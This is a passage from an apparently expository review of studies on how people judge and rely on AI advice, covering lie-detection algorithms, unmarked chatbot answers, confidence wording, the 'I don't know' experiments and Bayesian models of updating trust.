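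If the experimenters had drawn five transcripts at random, the AI would have got exactly one right about 10% of the time, two right 27% of the time and three right 35% of the time. If we weight the changes in accuracy in the hidden condition by these chances, the AI's advice would have raised accuracy by about 2.5 points on average, even if sets with four or five right answers had brought no benefit. Following the AI without knowing its accuracy would therefore have helped someone who used it on ordinary transcripts.

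Selecting the failures was a sensible way to vary accuracy while keeping the AI's description the same. It also resembles a danger Bhattacharya and colleagues have in mind, that someone who wants lies to spread could offer a bad lie detector to people who assume it works. People with a prior of 60% would be vulnerable to this. The experiment can't show how often people encounter such tools.

The selection also made the worst advisor's transcripts harder for participants, who did worse than chance on them. Their accuracy before any advice was 28%, compared with 41% and 37% on the other two sets. The impostors in them seem to have fooled both people and the AI, so the "bad" advisor was a fairly good advisor given five misleading transcripts. Participants didn't notice, since they rated all three sets about equally difficult and were no less confident on the worst advisor's set.

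Each advisor had only five transcripts, so any difference between advisors could come from the particular transcripts used. Comparisons between the hidden and disclosed conditions don't have this problem, because both groups read the same transcripts.

### Choosing whether to consult a lie detector

Participants in the game-show experiment saw the AI's guesses whether they wanted them or not. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), people could decide whether to consult an AI of undisclosed accuracy, and most declined.

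The researchers had 986 people write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the lie. They trained a language model on the statements, and it classified statements correctly 67% of the time. Another 2,040 people acted as judges. Each read one statement, knowing that half of the statements were lies, and earned 50p for classifying it correctly. Judges without access to the model were right 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

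In two of the four groups, judges could pay 5p for the algorithm's verdict, and about 32% did. In one of these groups, those who paid got a refund instead of the verdict. In the other, they followed the verdict 88% of the time. A third group saw the verdict for free without asking, and its judges agreed with it 57% of the time.

The 57% agreement rate overstates the algorithm's influence. Judges with no algorithm called only 19% of statements lies, while the algorithm called 64% lies. At those rates, the verdicts would agree about 41% of the time by chance, so seeing the algorithm's verdict seems to have raised agreement by about 16 points.

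Von Schenk and colleagues interpret the low demand as aversion to algorithms, but the price may explain some of it. Paying 5p for a better chance at 50p is worthwhile only if the algorithm is at least ten points more accurate than the judge. It was about 20 points more accurate, so buying was the better choice. But a judge who expected the algorithm to be right 65% of the time and themselves 60% had good reason to save the money. Those who bought the verdict were right 58% of the time, compared with 47% for those who didn't, and this difference earned them only about as much as they had paid.

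Judges cared about more than accuracy, since an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Judges who saw the verdict without asking for it accepted it 87% of the time when it was "true" but only 40% when it was "false". Among those who had paid for it, the figures were 94% and 85%. Someone can believe that an algorithm is probably right and still not want to accuse a stranger of lying because of its verdict.

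Another difference is that the judges saw the algorithm's verdict before making up their minds, while the game-show participants saw the advice after committing to a guess. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) studied *Golden Balls*, a television game in which contestants talk before deciding whether to cooperate, and used an algorithm to flag some of the videos. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, the flags helped viewers more when they appeared before the video than after it. Participants in the game-show experiment might have relied more on the best advisor if they had seen its guess before making their own.

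Von Schenk and colleagues also asked the judges how accurate they thought the algorithm was. Judges who gave higher estimates were no more likely to request its verdict. They were about six percentage points more likely to request it for each standard deviation increase in their belief that the algorithm was better than the average person, and about five points more likely for the same increase in their belief that it was better than they were.

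The researchers suggest that people who thought highly of the algorithm also thought they could beat it, and cite a positive correlation of 0.21 between the two ratings. But on the scale they describe, higher numbers mean that the algorithm is better than the judge, so a positive correlation means that people who thought highly of the algorithm tended to rate it higher relative to themselves. If the scale ran in reverse, their explanation would fit, but then the judges who thought themselves better than the algorithm would have been the most eager to consult it. The correlation is weak in either case, so a judge's opinion of the algorithm's accuracy is a poor guide to whether they think it is better than they are, and the deference rule depends on that comparison.

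## Judging an AI whose answers are never marked

Participants in the game-show experiment read five of the AI's guesses and still couldn't tell whether it was a good or bad advisor. People who use AI are often in the same position. Someone who asks a chatbot what a clause in their lease means may never find out whether its answer was right. They can compare the answer with what they already believe, but how much they learn about the chatbot depends on how reliable their own beliefs are.

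### Updating on the answer and the advisor together

Suppose a person is 70% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. They think an advisor is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin toss, so its expected accuracy is 70%. The advisor answers no. A good advisor would answer no 34% of the time, either because the answer is yes and it made a mistake (0.7 × 0.1 = 7%) or because the answer is no and it is right (0.3 × 0.9 = 27%). One that is no better than a coin toss would answer no 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the advisor is good falls from 50% to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.50), or about 40%.

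The person's confidence in their own answer falls to 50%, because they expected the advisor to be as accurate as themselves and the two opinions cancel out. If the advisor had answered yes, the chance that the advisor is good would have risen to 57% and the person's confidence in their own answer to 84%.

The person should work out both changes from their starting beliefs. If they first lower the advisor's expected accuracy to 66% because it disagreed, then use that figure to discount its answer, they will count the same disagreement twice and still be 54% sure of yes.

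The next table shows how the result depends on self-confidence.

| Self-confidence | Chance the advisor is good if it agrees | Chance the advisor is good if it disagrees | Confidence in own answer if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 57% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% | 89% |
| 100% | 64% | 17% | 100% |

If a person's confidence in their own answer is p_i, an advisor with accuracy *a* agrees with them with probability p_i·*a* + (1 − p_i)(1 − *a*). Each extra point of accuracy therefore raises the chance of agreement by 2p_i − 1 points, which is 0.4 points for a person who is 70% sure. Someone with no idea of the answer learns nothing about the advisor from whether it agrees, and someone who is certain learns as much as they would from a marked answer.

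Learning from unmarked answers is therefore slow. If the advisor in the example is good, a person needs about eight marked answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is. With unmarked answers that the person is 70% sure of, they need nearly 60.

This helps explain the game-show result. Participants were right on 35% of the transcripts, about what they would get by guessing among three contestants. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with a 20% accurate AI on 33% of transcripts and with a 60% accurate AI on 34%, so they could learn almost nothing about an AI's accuracy by comparing its guesses with their own.

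Merdes, Von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared epistemologists' best-known models of this kind of reasoning and found that subtle differences in their assumptions can change the results. One important assumption is how bad a bad advisor can be. Suppose the bad advisor is right only 10% of the time. After a disagreement, the chance that the advisor is good falls to 34%, but the person should stay 70% sure of their answer, because an advisor with an expected accuracy of 50% provides no evidence about a yes-or-no question.

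People's beliefs about a source and its claims also affect each other in practice. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) investigates this relationship. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes judging a source by whether its claims fit one's expectations from judging it by whether they turn out to be true. It uses simulations to show how misjudging the quality of their evidence harms otherwise ideal reasoners.

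### When agreement misleads

Overconfident people can badly misjudge an advisor, however many answers they compare. Suppose a person is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and an advisor on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will agree on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of questions. A person who knows their own accuracy can use this rate to work out that the advisor is right 90% of the time. A person who thinks they are right 90% of the time will conclude that the advisor is right only 60% of the time. They would also agree on 58% of questions if the accuracies were reversed, so the person can't tell from the agreement rate which of them is the expert.

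Shared mistakes also make agreement a misleading test of accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 70% of questions. An advisor that has learned from the same sources and makes the same mistakes will agree with them every time, though it is also right only 70% of the time. An advisor that is right 90% of the time will agree on just 66% of questions if its mistakes are independent of the person's, and on at most 80% if it is wrong only on questions the person also gets wrong. Near-total agreement therefore means that the advisor is about as accurate as the person, and so of little use to them. A chatbot that repeats whatever opinion the user has just expressed would also score perfectly on this test.

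In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied whether people judge an AI by whether it agrees with them. They asked 301 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants read 22 facts about the pair, such as their ages and how attractive the person had found the date. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer, without learning the correct one.

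People in a pilot study had answered the first 20 questions confidently and had mostly given the same answers. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions to match these usual answers on 40%, 70% or all of the questions, depending on the group. In every group, the model was right on 70% of these questions. On the last ten questions, where people in the pilot study had been unsure, the model's predictions were the same for everyone.

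Participants who had seen the most agreement rated the model's accuracy higher than those who had seen the least. On the last ten questions, they also switched to its predictions more often, by about half a standard deviation. The trend was similar whether the model was right or wrong.

The usual answer was also right on 70% of the first 20 questions. Two judges who are each right on 70% of two-choice questions can agree on anything from 40% to 100% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, and Lu and Yin's models covered the whole range. The model that participants relied on most had repeated the usual answers, including all the mistakes. The one they relied on least had been right on every question that most people got wrong, so it could have helped them most. Judging the models' accuracy by agreement would have been reasonable if the models' mistakes had been independent of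 people's, but Lu and Yin had designed the models so that this inference failed.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy after the first 20 questions. They set its accuracy to either 50% or 80%, and separately set how often it agreed with the usual answer to 50% or 80%. Participants relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer increased reliance. With the 80% accurate model, those who had seen more agreement seemed to rely on it less, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.166).

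The formula for agreement implies such a reversal. Once people know the advisor's accuracy, how often they agree with it is evidence about their own accuracy. If their mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's, someone who agrees with an 80% accurate advisor only half the time should conclude that they are right only half the time, and should rely on the advisor more. How often someone agrees with a 50% accurate advisor is not evidence about either of them. Lu and Yin suggest a similar explanation, that participants who often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt their own ability.

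A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Participants relied on the model less when it contradicted answers they were sure of, provided they had also been sure of the answers on which they agreed with it. If they had been unsure of those, the contradictions made no clear difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own ability at a task may therefore ignore a useful warning.

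The result depends partly on how accurate participants thought they were themselves. Those who had agreed with the model on questions they were unsure of gave lower estimates of both the model's accuracy and their own. Reliance varied across the groups in a similar way to the difference between the two estimates, as the deference rule implies. However, some groups had agreed with the model more often than others, so Lu and Yin excluded the 94 people who had agreed with it most. Excluding people because of how they behaved during the experiment reduces the benefit of random assignment, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the other two experiments.

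### Guessing ages from photographs

The photograph experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* measured how people's beliefs change when they receive advice but are never told whether it is correct. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Each of 377 Americans saw 160 faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, an AI labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

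About half the participants learned nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most people but worse than the best. They also learned that it correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21.

If we count a belief as right when it is on the correct side of 50%, participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterwards. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Someone who always followed the AI would have been more accurate than 91% of participants were after seeing its advice.

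Participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases. The published averages imply that when they did change it, they moved it by about 36 percentage points on average. This pattern fits the idea that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to change their judgment.

How far beliefs moved on average depended on where they started. The average change was about one percentage point or less when the AI confirmed a belief above 90% or below 10%, about 8 points when it contradicted a belief close to 50%, and much larger when it contradicted an extreme belief. For example, participants who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised it from 2.5% to 32% on average after the AI labelled the person over 21.

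Bayes' rule implies almost the opposite. The AI was 2.75 times as likely to label someone "over 21" if they were over 21 as if they were under 21. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, that label should multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75, whatever those odds were before. This would raise a belief of 45% to about 69%, but a belief of 2.5% to only about 7%.

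The researchers compared three models of what participants did:

- In the quasi-Bayesian model, people multiply odds but can give each source of evidence too much or too little weight. The best fit gave the AI's advice about half the weight it deserved and people's own beliefs about 80%.
- Under the contraction rule, each recommendation suggests a typical belief, and people move a fixed part of the way towards it. For "over 21", the typical belief was 85% and people moved 30% of the way.
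- Under weighted inertial updating, people leave their belief alone if it already fits the advice. If it doesn't, they move part of the way to the nearest belief that does. Someone below 50% who sees "over 21" moves 56% of the way to 50%.

The table shows the results of applying the fitted models to three starting beliefs after the AI has chosen "over 21". The 45% and 95% are representative values for the bands of beliefs the researchers reported.

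| Belief before advice | Participants' average afterwards | Bayes' rule | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 45% | about 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| 95% | about 95% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

The quasi-Bayesian model fails when the AI contradicts a strong belief, and the contraction rule wrongly implies that people become less sure when the AI agrees with them. Overall, the quasi-Bayesian model captured 42% of the predictable variation in participants' average responses, compared with about 91% for each of the others. The inertial model reached that level with only one adjustable number.

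When the researchers fitted the models to each person separately, however, the quasi-Bayesian model fit best for 38% of participants, more than either of the other two models. Many people may therefore combine evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires, even though the average response looks nothing like it.

The large changes after a contradiction may also be more reasonable than they look. Participants often gave extreme probabilities (14% of their estimates were between 96% and 100%), but their initial beliefs were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. Someone who says 2.5% but is often wrong when they feel that sure should change their estimate more than Bayes' rule implies for a belief of 2.5%. An unexpected disagreement can remind them how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

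If people judge an AI by their own confident answers, they should rely on it less after it contradicts one. The researchers found 3,122 cases where the AI contradicted a participant's extreme belief and the participant barely changed it. Participants then changed their belief on the next photograph 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But much of this gap arises because such cases are most common among people who seldom change their beliefs. With controls for this, the drop was only 0.7 points and could be due to chance, though a measure of movement towards the AI still showed a small decline. People's use of the advice showed no clear trend over the 160 photographs.

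### Why learning the accuracy changed so little

Participants who were told the AI's accuracy left their beliefs unchanged exactly as often as the others did, and they were no more accurate after advice (66.3% compared with 66.1%). This is most likely because the information barely changed their average expectation. In a survey after the last photograph, those who had read the 76% figure estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not.

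People who had read the figure were off by an average of 13.8 points in their individual estimates, compared with 18.4 points for those who had not. The average estimate still hardly moved, because disclosure corrected overestimates as well as underestimates.

It is less clear why people who had read 76% later answered 68%. Some may have forgotten the figure or doubted it. Others may have judged the AI by how often it agreed with them. Its recommendations matched participants' first beliefs on 62.5% of photographs, so someone who assumed their own beliefs were right would estimate its accuracy at about 62.5%, and a compromise between that and 76% would be close to 68%. The experiment didn't test this explanation. If participants' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the two would have agreed on only about 56% of photographs, so they probably tended to misjudge the same faces.

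Even if people had fully believed the disclosed figure, they might not have moved much further towards the AI's advice. On average, they moved 34% of the way from their own belief to the nearest one that fitted the advice. Ten more points of expected accuracy were associated with moving 3.4 percentage points further, so raising everyone's expectation from 67% to 76% would add only about three points, if expectations caused the difference. Ten more points of self-confidence were associated with moving 2.8 percentage points less.

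The researchers suggest that an overall accuracy figure may be too general to help, because it doesn't show which photographs the AI is likely to get right. They also note that it may matter more when people start with badly mistaken expectations. The game-show experiment fits this, since disclosing accuracy clearly reduced reliance only on the two weaker advisors.

### Long and confident answers

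A chatbot's answer usually comes with an explanation, so people have more to judge than they would with a label like "over 21". A feature of the answer is evidence of accuracy only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose people sound sure of themselves in 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. A confident tone then doubles the odds that an answer is right, which raises an expected accuracy of 60% to 75%. If a language model sounds sure just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the expectation should stay at 60%, and anyone who raises it to 75%, as they would for a person, will trust the model too much.

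In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge unmarked answers. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, usually with an explanation. The questions were multiple-choice problems from school and professional subjects or short trivia questions. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the probability that the model was right.

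The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer and which users don't normally see. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations lacked most of the information about mistakes that the models' internal confidence contained.

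Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than those who claimed less knowledge. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 29 points in both groups.

Part of this overestimate probably comes from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They selected similar numbers from different levels of model confidence, so the set included many hard questions, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of it correctly. As with the game show's worst advisor, participants may have had a reasonable expectation of the model's general accuracy and applied it to an unusually hard set. The sampling doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a wide range of difficulty should have made that easier.

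In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the answers. Participants were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of certainty. With GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one 34. But long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference too small to suggest a real effect.

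Because the researchers controlled the length, it couldn't help people judge accuracy in this experiment. It might help elsewhere, if a particular system tends to write more when its answers are more likely to be right. But a user who never learns which answers were right has no good way to find out whether it does.

Wording is more promising because developers can match it to a model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of doing this by analysing only the cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these cases, participants were better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers. The researchers didn't show anyone a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, so the effect of such a system on trust over time is unknown.

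Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. Participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if a person has a better one or can decline to answer.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments centred on the option to decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave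 a wrong answer. Participants didn't know this and never saw their answers marked.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When people could consult the AI, they declined only 6% and 3%. The table shows the results of the other three experiments. In the "paid" groups, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

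| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In the paid groups of the fourth experiment, people without AI lost an average of about three cents over the six questions, while people with AI lost about 36 cents.

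Payment made people more careful. In the fourth experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. In the fifth, where they couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answers, payment doubled the share of questions they got right, presumably because they rejected more of its advice. The researchers had predicted that payment would have a smaller effect on people's willingness to decline when AI was available, but none of the three experiments showed a clear difference.

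Participants had no way of knowing that the AI was nearly always wrong, though the researchers cite its errors to argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. In the unpaid part of the third experiment, average confidence in the final answer was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. If we read these ratings as probabilities, people expected to be wrong more often than right on their own, and right about three times in four with the AI. Under the payment rule, someone who believes this should decline to answer without AI and answer with it.

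That expectation was wrong for these questions, but a participant who was used to models like GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had some reason to trust an unnamed AI. When the researchers tried those three models on the questions, all of them failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

Participants might have become suspicious if they had written down their own answers before consulting the AI. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of being right on each question and thinks the AI is equally likely to be right 90% or 10% of the time. On open questions like these, two wrong answers will seldom match. If we assume they never do, one disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is the 90% kind from 50% to 43%, and six in a row lower it to 15%. Someone who asks the AI before thinking about the question has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

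The experiments can't show whether people stopped saying "I don't know" because they expected the AI to be accurate or because its answers were fluent, since nobody asked participants how often they thought the AI was right. A further experiment could separate the two explanations by telling people that the AI gets nearly all such questions wrong and checking whether they go back to saying "I don't know".

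## Learning from an AI's visible successes and failures

A programmer who runs code written by an AI soon finds out whether it works. People who can check answers this way can judge an AI by how often it is right instead of by whether it agrees with them. The more firmly they held their initial expectation of its accuracy, the less a given record of successes and failures should change it.

### The Beta-Bernoulli model

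The usual model adds each real answer, right or wrong (a Bernoulli trial), to the imagined record that represents a person's prior. If the prior is *p* and its strength is *S*, then after *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, expected accuracy is

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Someone who expects 80% accuracy with a prior strength of 10 reasons as if they had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. If they then see two right answers and three wrong ones, the total becomes 10 right out of 15, and their expectation falls to 67%. For someone who updates at half the rate, it falls only to about 73%. The table shows the same five answers with other prior strengths.

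| Prior strength | Expected accuracy by Bayes' rule | At half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 66% |
| 10 | 67% | 73% |
| 100 | 78% | 79% |

A person with a prior strength of 25 who followed Bayes' rule exactly would also end up at 73%. Researchers therefore can't tell from estimates made before and after the evidence whether someone underreacted or had a firmer prior. They have to measure prior strength separately.

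In this model, each new answer counts for less than the one before because it joins a longer record. With a prior strength of 10, the first answer makes up 1/11 of the record and the hundredth 1/110. The order of the answers doesn't affect the final estimate. The model assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes and that all questions are equally informative, so it leaves out the extra doubt that a mistake on an easy question can cause.

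### Updating at half the rate

In their experiment, Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's answers so that it got three out of ten questions right in grammar, six in travel planning and nine in the task with pictures. Participants did the tasks in different orders. After each question, they saw the correct answer and again stated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

The researchers inferred prior strength from participants' forecasts of what they would believe after a right or a wrong answer. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, a prior strength of *S* produces a gap of 1/(*S* + 1) between the two forecasts, so a gap of 20 percentage points implies a prior strength of 4, and a gap of 5 points implies 19.

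Given these strengths, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by only 52% as much as Bayes' rule required. The figure fell to between 47% and 49% when the researchers included less coherent replies or filled in missing strengths.

For the first answer in each task, this benchmark is essentially the participant's own forecast of how they would react, so part of the shortfall is that people reacted less than they had predicted. The hypothetical questions may have led them to exaggerate, since asking what someone would believe after one wrong answer suggests that their belief should change. If so, their priors were firmer and their updating less conservative than they seemed. Random errors in the estimated strengths would also make the measured rate too low.

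Slow updating was probably not the main reason for poor calibration, because ten answers are too few to correct a bad prior. Suppose a participant expects 65% accuracy in grammar, gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed answers, and then sees the AI get three questions right out of ten. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 47.5%, which is still 17.5 points too high. If they updated only half as far, their estimate would be about 56%, and the error would be roughly 9 points larger.

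### Estimates that didn't move

People left their estimates unchanged after most answers, although the average rate of 52% suggests small adjustments after each one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the 7,200 estimates were identical to the one before. Another 9% differed by less than five points. Among the estimates that changed, the average rate was 95% of what Bayes' rule required, with a 95% confidence interval from 83% to 108%.

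Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people either ignore an answer or learn from it correctly, because selecting only the estimates that moved also selects the larger changes. Suppose people update at half the rate Bayes' rule requires and round their estimates to the nearest ten. When Bayes' rule requires a change of 8 points, their private belief changes by 4. About 40% of them will cross a rounding boundary and report a change of 10 points, and the rest will report no change. The average change is still 4 points, but those who moved seem to have overreacted.

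Rounding is plausible here because the required changes were so small that many people would not bother to move a slider to report them. For someone who expects 65% accuracy with a prior strength of 10, a right answer should raise the estimate by about 3 points at the start of a task and by less than 2 at the end.

The participants whose estimates never changed in all 30 questions are harder to explain. They began each task about 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and were just as far away at the end. Everyone else began about 30.5 points away and finished 21 points away. The AI's results should have surprised both groups about equally, so initial accuracy doesn't explain why the first group never changed its estimates. These participants may have learned nothing or stopped reporting what they learned. Their choices could help settle this. If they delegated less after seeing the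 AI fail, their private beliefs probably changed even though their stated ones didn't.

Participants were more likely to change their estimate after a particular answer when the result was far from what they had expected. General trust in automation, AI literacy and self-confidence did not clearly predict whose estimates stayed flat through a task.

### How beliefs affected delegation

When Biswas and colleagues analysed expected accuracy and self-confidence together, ten more points of expected accuracy were associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and ten more points of self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. They conclude that beliefs about the AI were the main influence on delegation. But the difference in size between the two effects is small relative to their margins of error, so the results also fit the deference rule, which implies equal and opposite effects.

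The rule also implies that a person should switch from never delegating to always delegating once they expect the AI to be more accurate than they are. In practice, the change was gradual. Someone who delegated half the time when they expected 50% accuracy would delegate about 60% of the time if they expected 70%. This is probably partly because participants rated their confidence in the task as a whole, not in the particular question.

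Even among people who expected the same accuracy from the AI, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for pictures as for grammar. That comparison doesn't control for self-confidence, and participants may have felt more able to judge a sentence in their own language than to answer an unfamiliar question about a picture.

### Carrying expectations between tasks

Participants who expected ten points more of the AI at the end of one task expected 3 to 4 points more of it at the start of the next, depending on the analysis. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as carryover, meaning that people bring their opinion of the AI from one task to another.

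Some of the association arises because certain people, such as those who generally trust automation, have high expectations throughout. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points per ten and could have been due to chance.

But that comparison probably understates carryover. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to finish it with a high estimate too, then start the third with a more typical one. Their starting estimate falls just after their finishing estimate has risen, which hides any real carryover.

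The order of the tasks is better evidence because it did not depend on anyone's attitudes. When the AI had been ten points more accurate in the previous task, participants started the next one expecting its accuracy to be 0.9 points higher. They would therefore expect about 5 points more accuracy in a task that followed the picture questions than in one that followed grammar.

This looks like much less carryover, but the two figures can be reconciled because participants' beliefs changed much less than the AI's accuracy did. With a prior strength of 10 and updating at half the rate, ten more points of accuracy would raise a participant's belief by only 2.5 points by the end of a task. If 0.9 of those 2.5 points carried over, the rate would be about 3.5 points for every ten points of accuracy. This calculation is rough and can't separate the effect of seeing the AI fail from the effect of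 having just done grammar, because each level of accuracy occurred in only one task.

Participants also seem to have had little idea which tasks the AI would be good at. Among those who had finished the previous task with the same belief, average starting estimates for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points, although the AI's accuracy on them differed by up to 60 points.

Biswas and colleagues say that rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task, so any carryover is a bias. That is correct only if an AI's accuracy at one task provides no information about its accuracy at another. Participants had good reason to think the tasks might be related. The same system was doing all three, and an outdated or badly built one could be poor at all of them. The same researchers had also chosen all the questions, so hard questions in one task could suggest hard questions in the next.

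How much a person should carry over from one task to another depends on how strongly accuracy in the two tasks is correlated across the AI systems they might encounter. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and accuracy varies equally in both tasks. Someone who expected 70% accuracy in each, then lowered their estimate for grammar to 45%, should lower the one for travel planning by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points, to 62.5%. Leaving it at 70% would ignore useful evidence, and lowering it by the full 25 points would give that evidence too much weight. Participants carried over 3 to 4 points per ten, which would be right if the correlation were 0.3 to 0.4. The experiment provides no evidence about the true correlation, so it can't show whether they carried over too much or too little.

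The correlation is also likely to differ between pairs of tasks. Correcting grammar and improving style have more in common than correcting grammar and reading a picture. Someone who carried over their judgment of the AI from one task to the other to the same degree in both cases would be wrong in at least one. Biswas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Carryover is less justified in that case, since the algorithms may share little besides being called algorithms.

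Carryover does the most lasting harm when people can't check the AI's answers in the new task. If they can, a mistaken starting estimate loses influence as they see results. With a prior strength of 10, it has only half the weight in their current estimate after ten checked answers. But someone who has learned to trust an AI on grammar and then asks it about their lease may never find out if its answers are wrong.

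### Why failures count for more

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes three regularities that earlier research found in how trust in automation develops. Trust at one moment is close to trust the moment before, failures lower trust more than successes raise it, and trust becomes more stable with experience. Researchers call the second negativity bias. But all three would also appear in the expected accuracy of someone who followed the Beta-Bernoulli model exactly and thought the system was usually right.

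If expected accuracy is *m*, a failure lowers it in proportion to *m*, and a success raises it in proportion to 1 − *m*. At 80%, a failure has four times the effect of a success. A correct estimate needs this difference to stay correct, because an AI that is right 80% of the time has four successes for every failure. If successes and failures had equal effects, people's estimates would keep rising. When people expect an AI to be right less than half the time, successes should have the larger effect.

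*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured the asymmetry. In the study, 75 people viewed a series of pictures, then took a memory test with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen and one they hadn't. For each pair, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

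| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues compared the aid's failures and successes in cases where the participant's choices were the same. Failures changed trust about 3.1 times as much as successes when both choices were right, and 2.6 times as much when both were wrong. If we treat trust as expected accuracy, people who expected the aid to be right 72% to 76% of the time would show these ratios if they updated by Bayes' rule. Trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups by the end, so expectations in that range are plausible. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, but a reaction of this size isn't evidence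 that people are unfair to machines, and we don't need the perfect automation schema to explain it.

Other differences in the table are harder to explain with the Beta-Bernoulli model, in which trust depends only on whether the aid was right. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong than when both choices were right. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, in which the aid looks better compared with the person's own mistake. But the larger increase could also reflect sound reasoning, because a question the person got wrong was probably harder, and success on a hard question is stronger evidence of ability.

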